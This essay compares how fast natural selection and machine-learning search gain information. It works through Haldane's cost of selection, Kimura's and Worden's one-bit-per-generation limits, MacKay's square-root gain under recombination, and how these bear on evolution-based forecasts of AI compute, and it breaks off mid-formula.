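# Can computers search faster than evolution? Information gain in natural selection and machine learning

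## What is being compared, and in which units

Natural selection works as a kind of search. Organisms vary, and inherited traits that help them survive and breed in their environment become more common from one generation to the next. Over time, the DNA of a species comes to hold a good deal of information about how to live there. Engineers also run searches on computers. Some of these imitate natural selection closely, but the ones behind today's AI systems mostly do not.

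The relative speed of natural selection and machine learning matters because people draw conclusions about artificial intelligence from the history of life. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses an argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too, and before long. But evolution took nearly four billion years to produce the human brain, so engineers may also face a very long search. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used evolution's total computation as an upper bound on the computation engineers would need. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the website Astral Codex Ten, describes the dispute that followed with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rejects this method.

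The claim at issue is that evolution may search so slowly that its billions of years are poor evidence of how long engineers need. According to Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), the biologist Cynthia Kenyon said at a dinner that a graduate student can do things in an hour that evolution "could not do in a billion ...". Yudkowsky's own example is a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Unlike selection, people can design a part before the parts it will serve exist, change several parts at once, and learn from a single test.

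Kenyon's comment was a remark over dinner, not a measurement. Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize for directing the evolution of enzymes, by contrast called evolution a "tremendously powerful algorithm" at an event that Scientific American produced, because people can read DNA but cannot compose a sequence to do a job they want done, whereas evolution can. Both may be right, since Kenyon was talking about time and Arnold about which problems get solved at all.

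### Selection, mutation and recombination

An organism's genome is its full DNA sequence, a string made up of four kinds of chemical units called bases. The human genome has about three billion bases. Mutations, mostly copying errors, introduce variation. In mammals, about one base in a hundred million is copied incorrectly per generation, according to Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). Most mutations have no effect or are harmful.

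In biology, fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring, and selection occurs when individuals differ in fitness. Suppose a new mutation gives its carriers 3% more children. Chance may well eliminate it while only a few individuals carry it. For a small advantage *s*, the probability that it spreads through the population is about 2*s*, or 6% here. If it does spread, it takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to reach everyone in a population of size *N*. For 100,000 individuals, Yudkowsky gets 768 generations, or about 15,000 years at twenty years per generation.

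Recombination mixes two parents' genomes in their offspring. Through it, a grandchild can inherit two useful mutations that arose in different individuals and would otherwise only compete with each other.

A gene's effect can also depend on other genes, which biologists call epistasis. For example, gene B might give a 5% advantage, but only to carriers of gene A. If one individual in a hundred carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and B has about one chance in a thousand of spreading. Selection therefore can't do much for B until A becomes common. Many mathematical models leave out epistasis and assume additive fitness, meaning that each gene adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. Much of the dispute over evolution's speed is about whether that simplification is harmless.

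Selection can act on a population only if some individuals leave more offspring than others. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, call the amount of this variation in fitness the cost of selection. It is limited by the number of offspring that individuals can have, because a species whose members raise only a few young cannot survive losing most of them in every generation.

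### What a bit measures

A bit is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Finding one card among eight takes three yes-or-no questions, which cut the candidates from eight to four, then two, then one, so identifying it takes three bits. In general, picking out one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits. A DNA base is one of four, so it can hold two bits.

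The population geneticist Motoo Kimura was among the first to apply this measure to evolution. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he defined the information in an organism's genetic make-up by how improbable that make-up would be if it had arisen by chance. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) gives the example of two species, one in which half the individuals have blue eyes and half brown, and another in which all have blue. The second species has one bit more information, because its eye colour is fixed at one of two equally likely options. Halving the spread of body weights, from 10 kilograms either side of the average to 5, also adds one bit.

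Hledík and colleagues compare an evolving population with the same population as it would be without selection. If selection reliably fixes *n* bases that would otherwise be random, the gain is 2*n* bits. If two variants of a gene would be equally likely without selection, raising the better one's probability to three in four yields about 0.19 bits, and small biases like this at thousands of places in a genome can add up to a lot.

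These authors differ in what they count. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. Hledík and colleagues prove that this information can never exceed the information in the genotype, and may be much less. Two figures in bits per generation can therefore differ even if both are correct.

Bits can also measure the deaths. If two parents have sixteen children and only two of those breed, selection has halved the number three times, which is three bits. The main dispute is whether a species can gain more information than this count allows. In this literature, a speed limit is an upper bound on the information that selection can add to a population per generation. The complexity bound is the most information that selection can maintain in a genome while mutation keeps damaging it.

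### How searches on a computer proceed

A genetic algorithm is a program that improves a population of candidates by the same steps as evolution. Watkins lists them in *Precision of adaptation*: the program copies the candidates, mutates the copies, recombines them if the algorithm is sexual, computes the fitness of each, and then selects. Programmers call the recombination crossover, and fitness here is the score the program uses to select.

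*Biological Evolution and Information Acquisition* (Potter, 2026) describes a small example without crossover. A hundred creatures have 200 genes each, and every gene starts at random as either good (1) or bad (0). A creature's fitness is the number of its good genes. In each round every creature has two children, each gene in a child has a 0.2% chance of flipping, and the program keeps the best hundred of the two hundred children. At that mutation rate about two children in three are exact copies of their parent. The scores still climb, then either reach 200 or stall below it, depending on the mutation rate. The stall is a simple example of a complexity bound, and it happens because mutation does more damage the more good genes a creature already has. With 150 good genes and 50 bad, three random flips in four lower its fitness.

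An evolution strategy works on a vector of numbers, such as the connection strengths in a neural network. It makes many randomly perturbed versions of the vector, scores each version, and moves the vector towards those that scored best. Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies are both score-only searches, in which the program receives only each candidate's score or rank, with no information about which parts of the candidate caused a bad score.

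Gradient descent also uses the candidate's internal structure. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and a large language model has billions of them. The training program runs the model, measures its error, and uses calculus to work out how a slight increase in each parameter would change that error. It then adjusts all the parameters at once in the direction that most reduces the error.

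The kind of feedback a model gets is separate from the method used to adjust it. In supervised learning, the training data include the correct answer for each example. The main case is predicting the next word of a text. The model spreads its probability over possible next words, and the error is larger the less probability it gave to the word that came next. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a complete attempt at a task, called an episode, and the only feedback is how well the attempt went. A game of chess is an episode, and the only feedback on sixty moves may be a win, a draw or a loss. Engineers commonly use gradient descent with both kinds of feedback, though in reinforcement learning they have to estimate the gradient from the results of episodes. They can also run an evolution strategy on examples with known answers, but then they use only the score.

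Conversely, Ogbunugafor and Mian (2022) treat selection as an algorithm for learning which genotype is superior. They use the Moran model, a standard model of selection in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, and compare its efficiency with that of a Bayesian learner, which revises its probabilities as observations come in.

### Four denominators

A rate is a gain divided by some unit, and writers on this subject use four different units. Population geneticists divide by the generation. People who study search algorithms usually divide by the evaluation, which is one trial of one candidate and corresponds in biology to one individual's life. Engineers with deadlines care about gain per second, and people who pay for the computers care about gain per FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers and the usual unit for training compute.

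The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three populations each gain one bit per generation: ten million people, a flask of a billion bacteria, and the two hundred simulated children in Potter's program, on a computer that runs a hundred generations a second.

| Population | Length of a generation | Bits per generation | Bits per evaluation | Bits per second |
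|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million people | 20 years | 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A billion bacteria | 30 minutes | 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Potter's simulated children | 0.01 seconds | 1 | 0.005 | 100 |

The three are equal per generation. The people do a hundred times better than the bacteria per evaluation, but about 350,000 times worse per second.

Generations are especially easy to confuse with evaluations. Yudkowsky's speed limit applies to a whole gene pool, not to each organism in it, as he stresses in his second essay. Shulman and Bostrom cite estimates of 10¹⁹ insects alive at present and 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ prokaryotes (bacteria and similar cells without a nucleus). These belong to many separately evolving species, but a single generation of one species can still contain billions of trials. A process that gets one bit from a billion trials is extremely inefficient per trial, but it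 may still be quick if the trials are short and all run in parallel.

Comparing rates over time can also mislead. Kimura estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, or one bit every five years. That rate, which is very slow next to any computer's, leaves out everything that animals learn while alive. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of twenty years. He assumes two updates a second, which he considers conservative. Even if the true rate is a hundred times lower, each brain goes through millions of steps of learning for every step of selection on the human genome.

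The FLOP is the most useful of the four units for estimating how much computation an engineer would need, but the hardest to apply to nature, which tests organisms without doing arithmetic. Any figure for evolution depends on what one chooses to simulate. Scoring one of Potter's creatures takes about 200 additions. Suppose that scoring a human meant simulating a brain up to the age of twenty. Shulman and Bostrom put the brain at just under 10¹¹ neurons and the simplest neuron models at about 1,000 FLOP per second of simulated time, so one evaluation would take around 6 × 10²² FLOP. Electrically realistic neurons would take over a thousand times more. They also think an adequate test could plausibly need far fewer operations than simulating a whole life.

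### The three main views

Kimura, Worden and Yudkowsky hold that evolution is inherently slow because selection acts only through which individuals breed, so a species gains on the order of one bit of information per generation. Worden puts the upper limit at about log₂(*N*/2) bits for a species with *N* offspring per mating pair. For sixteen offspring, this gives three bits, the same as the count of deaths above.

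The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that a population with recombination can gain far more, on the order of √*G* bits per generation for a genome of *G* bits. His argument assumes that fitness is additive, an assumption Worden considers absurd. Hledík and colleagues, including Nick Barton, have since proved an upper bound that grows with population size. The bound allows for fast gains but doesn't show that any species achieves them.

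The forecasters who reason from evolution to AI hold that evolution's search was enormous, whether or not it was efficient, and that repeating it would take a vast amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom judged that simply repeating it would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power). They thought a better-designed search might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but could not tell which.

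## The argument for one bit per generation

The one-bit limit grew out of a 1957 calculation by J.B.S. Haldane, one of the founders of population genetics. He asked how many individuals must die or fail to breed before one variant of a gene can replace another. His paper, *The Cost of Natural Selection*, appears in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990).

### Haldane's count of deaths

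Haldane imagined a sudden change in the environment, such as smoke pollution or a new predator, that makes a formerly harmful variant, A, more useful than its rival, *a*. Because A used to be harmful, it starts out rare. In the simplest case, every individual has one copy of the gene, and carriers of *a* survive at 1 − *k* times the rate of carriers of A. If *q* is the frequency of *a*, selection kills a fraction *kq* of the population each generation, so *q* falls by about *kq*(1 − *q*).

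Haldane then added up the deaths over all the generations that A needs to spread. Stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner by the same factor, so *k* cancels out. For weak selection the total is

*D* = ln(1/*p*₀)

where *p*₀ is the starting frequency of A and *D* counts deaths in multiples of the population size. If A starts at one in ten thousand, *D* is 9.2, so over the whole replacement about nine times as many individuals die from selection as are alive at any one time. Starting at one in a hundred lowers this to 4.6, and starting at one in a million raises it to 13.8. Very strong selection is cheaper. If no carrier of *a* survives at all, the replacement takes one generation and costs about one population.

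Most animals have two copies of each gene, which usually raises the number of deaths needed for A to replace *a*. While A is rare, nearly all its carriers have one copy of A and one of *a*. If one copy of A gives little of the benefit, A spreads slowly and more individuals die in the process. For such species, Haldane calculated total deaths ranging from about 10 times the population size, when one copy is as good as two, to about 100 times, when one copy does nothing. He took 30 times as a representative value.

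A species that replaces one gene every *n* generations therefore loses roughly 30/*n* of its reproductive capacity to selection. For *n* = 300 the loss is about 10%, which Haldane thought plausible. For *n* = 7.5 fitness would fall to 2% of the optimum, which he thought few species could survive. At one replacement per 300 generations, two related species that differ in 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. Haldane compared this with an estimate from fossils that a new mammal species takes about 500,000 years to form, and called the agreement satisfactory. It's a weak check, since both the 300 and the 1,000 were his own rough guesses. He also wrote that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision".

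The biologist P. J. Darlington later compared six hypothetical cases and concluded that Haldane had overestimated the cost. It is lower, for example, when selection is strong and fast, or when a variant takes over a small local group and that group then displaces others. Darlington still thought the cost was high enough that complex organisms in changing environments never finish adapting.

Haldane doubted that a species could reduce the number of deaths by selecting several genes at once. His example was a population of 10¹² bacteria that reproduce asexually. If three useful variants each occur in one bacterium in ten thousand, about one bacterium in the population has all three. Its descendants can take over, perhaps faster than the three variants could one after another. But the number of deaths depends on the logarithm of the starting frequency, and ln(10¹²) is three times ln(10⁴), so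 selecting the variants together takes as many deaths as selecting them one at a time.

### From deaths to bits

Kimura calculated that a variant adds log₂(1/*p*) bits of information when it spreads from frequency *p* to the whole population. This is Haldane's formula with a different base for the logarithm. De Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, credit Kimura with observing that Haldane's cost is exactly the information gained. In the simplest case, each population's worth of deaths yields 1/ln 2, or 1.44, bits. A variant that starts at one in ten thousand requires 9.2 populations' worth of deaths and adds 13.3 bits.

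The rate follows directly. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, gives it as

*H* = *L*ₑ/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 *L*ₑ bits per generation

where *L*ₑ is the fitness that a population loses while it is replacing genes, measured on a logarithmic scale. A gain of one bit per generation needs *L*ₑ = 0.69, which means that selection removes half the population every generation.

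Kimura calculated *L*ₑ rather than measuring it. He assumed that mutation rates and dominance (how much effect a single copy of a gene has) evolve to the point where harmful mutations and gene replacements together burden the species least. Using Haldane's figure of one replacement per 300 generations and an estimate of the damage done by inbreeding, he got *L*ₑ = 0.199, or about 0.29 bits per generation. The same calculation predicted a mutation rate and a degree of dominance close to those observed in fruit flies, which lends the assumption some support.

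Kimura used this rate to calculate his total of about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian. Multiplying 0.29 by 500 million gives 1.45 × 10⁸, so the total fits a generation time of about a year. He noted that an independent estimate of the information in a human organism ranged from 10⁷ to 10⁹ bits. His total falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence.

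The figure of 0.29 bits per generation is better read as an upper limit. At one replacement per 300 generations, it implies 87 bits per replacement, but a variant that starts at a frequency of one in ten thousand adds only 13 bits, or 27 counting both copies of the gene. At 13 bits per replacement, the rate would be about 0.04 bits per generation. Dominance probably explains the difference. When a single copy of a useful variant has little effect, many more individuals die before the variant takes over, and Kimura's formula also converts those extra deaths into bits.

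Kimura's measure also assigns more bits to a new mutation's spread in a larger population. *Substitution load revisited* points out that Haldane was thinking of variants already present in the population, but some adaptation comes from new mutations, which start as a single copy. In a population of 100,000 with two copies of each gene, a new mutation starts at a frequency of one in 200,000 and adds 17.6 bits if it takes over. In a population of ten million, the same mutation adds 24.3 bits, though the resulting genomes are identical. So Kimura's bits measure how far selection has moved a population from its starting point, which can differ from how much information its genomes contain about the environment.

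### Worden's bound

Robert Worden's 1995 paper *A Speed Limit for Evolution* sets a limit on what Worden calls genetic information in the phenotype, meaning in bodies and behaviour. The measure depends on how tightly a population clusters on particular values of each trait. In his eye-colour example, the share of the population with blue eyes rises from half to all. Worden's measure gives one bit for this change, and so does Kimura's formula, since log₂(1/0.5) = 1.

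The two measures agree whenever a population starts out evenly spread over the possibilities, but otherwise they can differ greatly. Suppose one individual in ten thousand has blue eyes, the rest have brown, and blue then spreads to everyone. Kimura's formula gives 13.3 bits. Worden's measure gives about 0.0015, because the population had little variation to lose.

Worden leaves the DNA aside on the grounds that the number of bases in a genome has no simple relation to the amount of design in the animal. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a supporting case from the NK model, a standard mathematical model of epistasis. Suppose a genome has five million bases and the effect of each depends on all the others. A population that starts from a random sequence will collect only about 17 useful mutations before it gets stuck at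 a point where any single further change would reduce fitness. Selection now protects every base, so counting two bits per protected base would give ten million bits. But apart from those 17 or so changes, the sequence is as random as it was at the start.

Worden's bound is easiest to see in a population that reproduces without sex or mutation. If there are *N* offspring for every two parents and the population stays the same size, two of the *N* survive on average. Even if every offspring of the best type survives, that type's share of the population can grow by a factor of at most *N*/2 per generation. Each doubling counts as one bit, so the gain is at most log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation. With sixteen offspring, the share can grow eightfold, which is three bits. A type that starts as one in 4,096 of the population therefore needs at least four generations to take over, a gain of twelve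 bits.

Worden says that the bound is easy to show for this case. He adds that harmful mutations and the time spent waiting for useful ones can only lower the rate. Most of the 1995 paper is an attempt to extend the bound to sexual reproduction with recombination, and to populations that are finite or divided into groups. He concedes that the mathematics of this part was not rigorous and that a complication he had overlooked might upset the result, though he expected any such effect to be small. When MacKay put the word "proved" in quotation marks, Worden agreed that he had a point. The dispute is about sexual species, and for them the bound is a conjecture supported by an argument.

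The bound also applies only to long-run averages. Worden's example is a mole whose genome still contains the instructions for eyes but has a gene that switches them off. If its descendants moved back into the light, they could regain working eyes within a few generations, far faster than the bound allows.

### A trait worth forty bits

To show how slow selection can be in practice, Worden considers a new trait, such as an organ that lets a fish sense electric fields, that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The chance that an individual has all 40 bits right by luck is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in 10¹², so the trait will almost certainly never appear in one step. Worden therefore splits it into ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%.

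At the first stage, one individual in sixteen has the right four bits by chance. With a 2% advantage, these individuals need about 130 generations to become half the population, and only then can the second stage effectively begin. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, so the forty bits accumulate at 0.03 bits per generation, well below the limit. Worden leaves out the time each new stage takes to appear, which would lower the rate further.

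The result depends heavily on the stages having to come one after another. If they were ten improvements, each useful without the others, all ten could spread through a sexual population during the same 130 generations, and the rate would be ten times higher. Worden thinks the parts of a complex organ depend on one another too much for this. He compares such an organ to a high-wire act, in which one wrong detail ruins the whole. This dependence is plausible for some organs, but Worden assumes it in his example without testing it. He says the argument isn't rigorous and that others may find holes in it.

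### What the limit would mean for brains

Worden also applies the limit to the brain. Trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, and he reasons that such eyes would have been useless without a brain to process what they saw. He puts the time since then at about 100 million generations. If a species gains at most about one bit per generation for its whole body, the brain's share might be a tenth of a bit. This limits the design of any animal brain to about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. The tenth is illustrative, so the total could easily be several times higher or lower even if the one-bit limit is right.

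The human brain did most of its growing in the last two million years, which is less than 1% of that time. Worden concludes that at most a few percent of its design is new compared with the brains of other primates, and that human brains mostly have more of the same circuits. His own assumptions suggest even less. At twenty years per generation, two million years is 100,000 generations, and a tenth of a bit in each comes to 10,000 bits, or 0.1% of the total. (Worden puts the same period at 10,000 generations, which would make a generation 200 years long.)

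Worden then argues against a theory by Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues that the mental operation behind grammar appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years. He assumes that the operation needed 24 bits of new design and that about 8,000 people were breeding at the time, and estimates a chance of about one in 2,000 that one of them got it by luck. He says that one can safely dismiss an account that needs an event rarer than one in a billion, but one in 2,000 is far more likely than that. The general conclusion that humans have little new brain design is stronger than this argument about language, though it depends entirely on the one-bit limit.

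### Yudkowsky's use of the limit

In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky uses the limit to argue that what evolution has achieved in 3.85 billion years need not be beyond human intelligence. He is answering an objection to the claim that people design things far faster than evolution does, which is that evolution has had so long that its total achievement might still exceed anything people could do.

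He starts from the three bits for sixteen children, but puts the figure for mammals at roughly one bit. Many mammal couples have more than the four children that one bit would require, but selection does not reliably eliminate all but the fittest. All the variants in the gene pool have to share that one bit. Suppose that one mutation gives its carriers 50% more offspring and another gives 1% more. An animal with only the first will very often outbreed an animal with only the second, so the spread of the first mutation interferes with the spread of the second.

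At one bit per generation, 100 million generations yield at most 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes. That is the text of about twenty books, based on Peck and Waxman's estimate that 49 megabytes is equivalent to about 80 books of average length. Yudkowsky also argues that animals probably reached their complexity bound within 100 million generations of the first multicellular life. On this view, evolution has replaced old complexity with new over the last 600 million years without adding to the total, so the extra time does little to support the objection.

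If both limits hold, the age of life is no evidence that evolution has built up more design than people could. The design could still have been very hard to find, because the limits apply only to the length of the instructions. Twenty books' worth of instructions could have taken any number of failed attempts to produce.

Yudkowsky took the speed limit from others. He writes only that he is "informed" that it holds for sexual species. He had also estimated that a mammal can have at most 25 megabytes of useful DNA, but he simulated a sexual population to check this figure and withdrew it when the results didn't match. He kept the one-bit limit because it fits the observed pace of evolution, since no one sees species gain thousands of bits per generation. A later summary on the forum LessWrong traces the three-bit step to Worden and concludes that Worden was either wrong or relying on additional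 assumptions.

### The hidden premise

One such assumption, that the population is infinite, goes back to Haldane. In a later paper, *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, Kimura notes that Haldane made this assumption to get his figure of one replacement per 300 generations. In an infinite population, gene frequencies follow fixed equations, without chance. Every combination of genes, however rare, also exists from the start, including the ideal individual with every useful variant. Haldane measured the loss of fitness against that ideal. In a real species with 100 useful variants that each occur in half the population, the probability that a given individual has all of them is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the ideal individual almost certainly does not exist.

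The argument also allows only a single gain per generation for the whole population, shared among all the genes. This is correct for organisms that reproduce asexually, because the winning combination has to be present in one individual, whose descendants then displace everyone else. Their share of the population can grow only as fast as they can breed. Worden can prove this case, and Haldane's bacteria are another example of it.

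With recombination, the winning combination of variants doesn't have to exist at the start, because variants that spread separately can come together later. When an individual that lacks several of them dies, that one death helps all of them to spread. De Vladar and Barton therefore write that the equality between Haldane's cost and the information gained holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination. MacKay's much higher rate also depends on recombination.

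## Models in which selection gains information faster

MacKay described his model in a 1999 preprint, *Rate of information acquisition by a species subject to natural selection*, and in chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). The model works like Potter's program, but the genome has *G* bits instead of 200 genes, and recombination is optional. Fitness is the number of good bits. In every generation, *N* parents have 2*N* children, and the fitter half become the next parents, a scheme breeders call truncation selection.

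A random genome, in which half the bits are good, holds no information about the environment, while a perfect genome holds *G* bits. The average rate of gain from random to perfect is therefore *G* divided by the number of generations it takes, however we measure the information in the genomes in between.

### Mutation alone

Suppose that a fraction ½ + *δ* of a parent's bits are good, and that mutation flips *n* bits in an average child. Because good bits outnumber bad ones, the average child loses 2*δn* good bits. Some children do better than average, though, and the standard deviation that mutation creates among them is about √*n*. Keeping the better half of a bell-shaped distribution raises its mean by 0.8 standard deviations. Some spread also remains from earlier generations, which brings the total to about 1.25√*n*. Selection therefore gains 0.8 × 1.25√*n*, or √*n*, and the net result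 is

gain = √*n* − 2*δn* good bits per generation.

Selection needs mutation to supply variation, but too much mutation does more damage than selection can repair. The best compromise is *n* = 1/(16*δ*²) flips per child, which gains 1/(8*δ*) good bits per generation. When three quarters of the bits are good, these are one flip and half a good bit. Near perfection, both figures fall to about 0.25.

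The formula no longer contains *G*, so a longer genome does not gain information any faster. Going from a random genome to a perfect one takes about *G* generations, an average of one bit per generation, even with the mutation rate set to its best value at every step. This agrees with the count of deaths in the previous section, since MacKay's couples have four children each and log₂(4/2) is one.

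### Recombination

In the simplest version with recombination, a child takes each bit at random from one of its two parents. On average this costs nothing, because shuffling good bits between genomes doesn't destroy any. It also creates far more variation than mutation can safely supply. If a fraction *f* of the bits are good, two parents differ at about 2*f*(1 − *f*)*G* places, and at each of these the child has an even chance of getting the good bit. After adding the differences between couples, the standard deviation among all the children is about 0.78√(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*). Selection again gains 0.8 standard deviations, so

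gain ≈ 0.62 √(*f*(1 − *f*)*G*) good bits per generation.

For a genome of 10,000 bits, half of them good, the first generation gains 0.62 × 50, or about 31 good bits. The gain shrinks as the population runs out of bad bits, and the whole climb takes about 2.5√*G* generations, or 252 here. That averages 40 bits per generation. The two formulas give these percentages of good bits, with the best possible mutation rate throughout:

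| Generation | Mutation alone | Recombination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 54% | 65% |
| 100 | 55% | 79% |
| 200 | 57% | 97% |
| 252 | 58% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Selection is no stronger in the right-hand column. Half the children die in both cases, and the mean moves by the same 0.8 standard deviations per generation. In general, the number of standard deviations a trait's average can move in one generation is at most the standard deviation of relative fitness, which is 1 when half the population dies and the rest breed equally. *A geometric speed limit for acceleration by natural selection in evolutionary processes* (Hoshino, Nagayama and colleagues, 2022) refines this limit by separating the contributions of selection and mutation. The refined limit also applies to averages and does not measure information in bits. MacKay's population stays within the basic limit.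 Recombination helps because it keeps restoring the spread that selection reduces.

### MacKay's own ceiling

MacKay also worked out how large the population has to be. The environment affects the next generation only by determining which *N* of the 2*N* children breed. There are nearly 2²ᴺ ways to choose them, so the choice can carry at most about 2*N* bits, or one bit per child born. For *N* = 100, the limit is 196 bits.

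A population that gains √*G* bits per generation must therefore have at least about √*G* members, or around a hundred for *G* = 10,000. In a much smaller population, chance would eliminate many of the good bits before selection could spread them. Making the population much larger than √*G* raises the upper limit on the gain but does little to increase the gain itself, since the formula for the gain does not include the population size *N*.

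The upper bound is loose because it counts everything an observer could learn from a complete list of the survivors, whereas a sexual population retains only what shows up in its genes after reshuffling.

According to Worden, MacKay also simulated finite populations, crossovers that were more likely in some places than others, and a fitness function that included products of pairs of bits. The √*G* rate still held under all of these changes. Andrews and Salzberg generalised the models in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* to help explain when genetic algorithms have an advantage over hill-climbing, which makes random changes to a candidate and keeps the improvements.

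### Worden's reply

Worden accepts that MacKay's results follow from MacKay's assumptions, but he disputes the assumptions. His 2022 paper, which he calls a postscript to his 1995 paper, first disputes the measure of information and then the assumption that fitness is additive.

Worden points out that a string of *G* bits always has *G* bits in it, whatever their values. MacKay gets a gain only by labelling some values "fit", and Worden says no real observer could tell which those are. But the result does not depend on MacKay's labels. If a species has 10,000 traits like the eye colours in Worden's example, with half the population having each version of each trait, it gains 10,000 bits by Worden's measure when one version of each takes over. In MacKay's model this takes 252 generations, which is 40 times faster than Worden's limit for couples with four children. Worden's conjecture that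 the limit extends to sexual species therefore fails in at least this case, unless he uses the objection to additive fitness to rule the case out.

Worden also argues that since MacKay's organisms have only about *G* different levels of fitness, their genomes can express no more than log₂ *G* bits, or about 13 bits for a genome of 10,000. This would be right if random genomes were equally likely to reach every level, but a random genome has a perfect score with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so a population of perfect scorers is 10,000 bits away from chance. He adds that it would be an amazing coincidence for so many different genomes to have exactly equal fitness. These ties occur because MacKay's model gives every bit the same weight. With unequal weights they disappear, and the gain still grows as √*G* as long as a few bits don't dominate.

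The case against additive fitness is stronger. A protein works only if it folds into the right shape, which depends in a complicated way on its whole sequence. If fitness were a sum over DNA bases, one could swap any good base for any other without affecting how well the protein worked, which Worden calls a travesty of modern chemistry. His other example is the Krebs cycle, a loop of chemical reactions in cells. Each reaction needs its own enzyme, so fitness is at least a product of the enzymes' contributions, and it is zero if any contribution is zero.

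The enzyme cycle is a smaller problem for the model than the protein fold. Truncation selection uses only the ranking of the children, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. If each enzyme in the cycle comes in a version that works at 100% and another that works at 99%, MacKay's derivation holds almost unchanged. The derivation fails only when factors are zero, but living organisms already have a working cycle, and most of the variation among them is between versions that work. A protein's fold is a real counterexample because its parts depend on each other and recombination can break up good combinations. Hledík and colleagues note that recombination can be a disadvantage when adaptation depends on such combinations.

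MacKay's stated assumption was also weaker than the one Worden attacks. He required fitness to be "locally a roughly linear function of the genome", meaning that many small changes are available and their effects roughly add up. Height and many other traits come close to this. Hledík and colleagues cite genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA and traits of large numbers of people, as evidence that polygenic traits (those influenced by many genes of small effect) are common.

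In MacKay's model, with a million bits per genome, it takes around 2,100 generations before half the population has all of any particular set of forty good bits, which is longer than the 1,300 generations in Worden's own calculation. Worden thinks a rate of 1,000 bits per generation implies that a 40-bit trait, such as his fish's electric sense, could evolve in one generation, but the first generation only raises the share of good bits from 50% to about 50.03%. The total information gain is high because the other 999,960 bits improve during the same period. For the same reason, Worden is mistaken that MacKay's rate would support the theory of Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues that the basis of grammar appeared in a single event.

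Sex does not help a single variant take over faster, as Worden says, but many variants can take over at once, even if each trait is built in strict sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that a species has 1,000 independent traits, each evolving as slowly as the electric sense, at 0.03 bits per generation. The species then gains 30 bits per generation. This requires a standard deviation in fitness of at most about 30%, which is possible for animals that raise several young. To bring the total back to one bit, Worden would need interdependence between traits as well as within them.

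He also objects that bad variants should vastly outnumber good ones, and that good ones take many generations to appear. This would limit how long the fast rate can last. MacKay's population starts with both versions of every bit already common. Recombination can sort this existing variation quickly, but the species then has to wait for new mutations.

MacKay and Worden also disagreed about whether fitness should be absolute or relative. MacKay said that in Worden's model an organism's genes fix its chance of having children, regardless of its competitors. Worden calls this a red herring, but it matters a good deal when selection acts weakly on many genes. If fitness were absolute and each of 10,000 good bits increased the number of children by 1%, a perfect organism would have 1.01⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as many as a random one, or about 4 × 10²¹, which no species could achieve. If organisms compete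 for a fixed number of places, an individual only has to be somewhat better than its current rivals, and that standard rises as they improve.

### A bound that needs no additive fitness

Hledík and colleagues proved a bound that allows any form of epistasis and any amount of recombination. It relies on their comparison of evolution with and without selection, which doesn't require anyone to label genes as good or bad. If an outcome *u*, over many reruns from the same start, has probability *ψ*(*u*) with selection and *φ*(*u*) without, the information is

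*D* = Σ *ψ*(*u*) log₂[*ψ*(*u*)/*φ*(*u*)].

Mathematicians call this quantity relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if selection makes no difference, and it grows as selection makes unlikely outcomes common. For MacKay's genome of 10,000 bits, it is about 2,600 bits after 100 generations of recombination and 10,000 at the end. The first generation adds 31 good bits to the genome but only 0.3 bits of relative entropy, because raising each bit's probability of being good from 50% to 50.3% is barely distinguishable from chance. The average rate is therefore still fast by this measure, but counting good bits exaggerates the early gains.

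The outcome *u* can be an organism's phenotype, its genotype, or the state of the whole population, meaning the share of individuals with each genotype. Information about the population is always at least as large as information in the genotype, and can be larger because selection also affects how varied a population is. The proof limits the total information for the population, and this limit also applies to genotypes and phenotypes.

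The bound is

Δ*D* ≤ *kN*⟨*C*⟩ bits per generation.

Δ*D* is the information the population gains in one generation, and *N* is the population size. *k* is the number of parents of each offspring that selection influences, so it is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection,

*C* = Σ *x*ᵍ *w*ᵍ log₂ *w*ᵍ,

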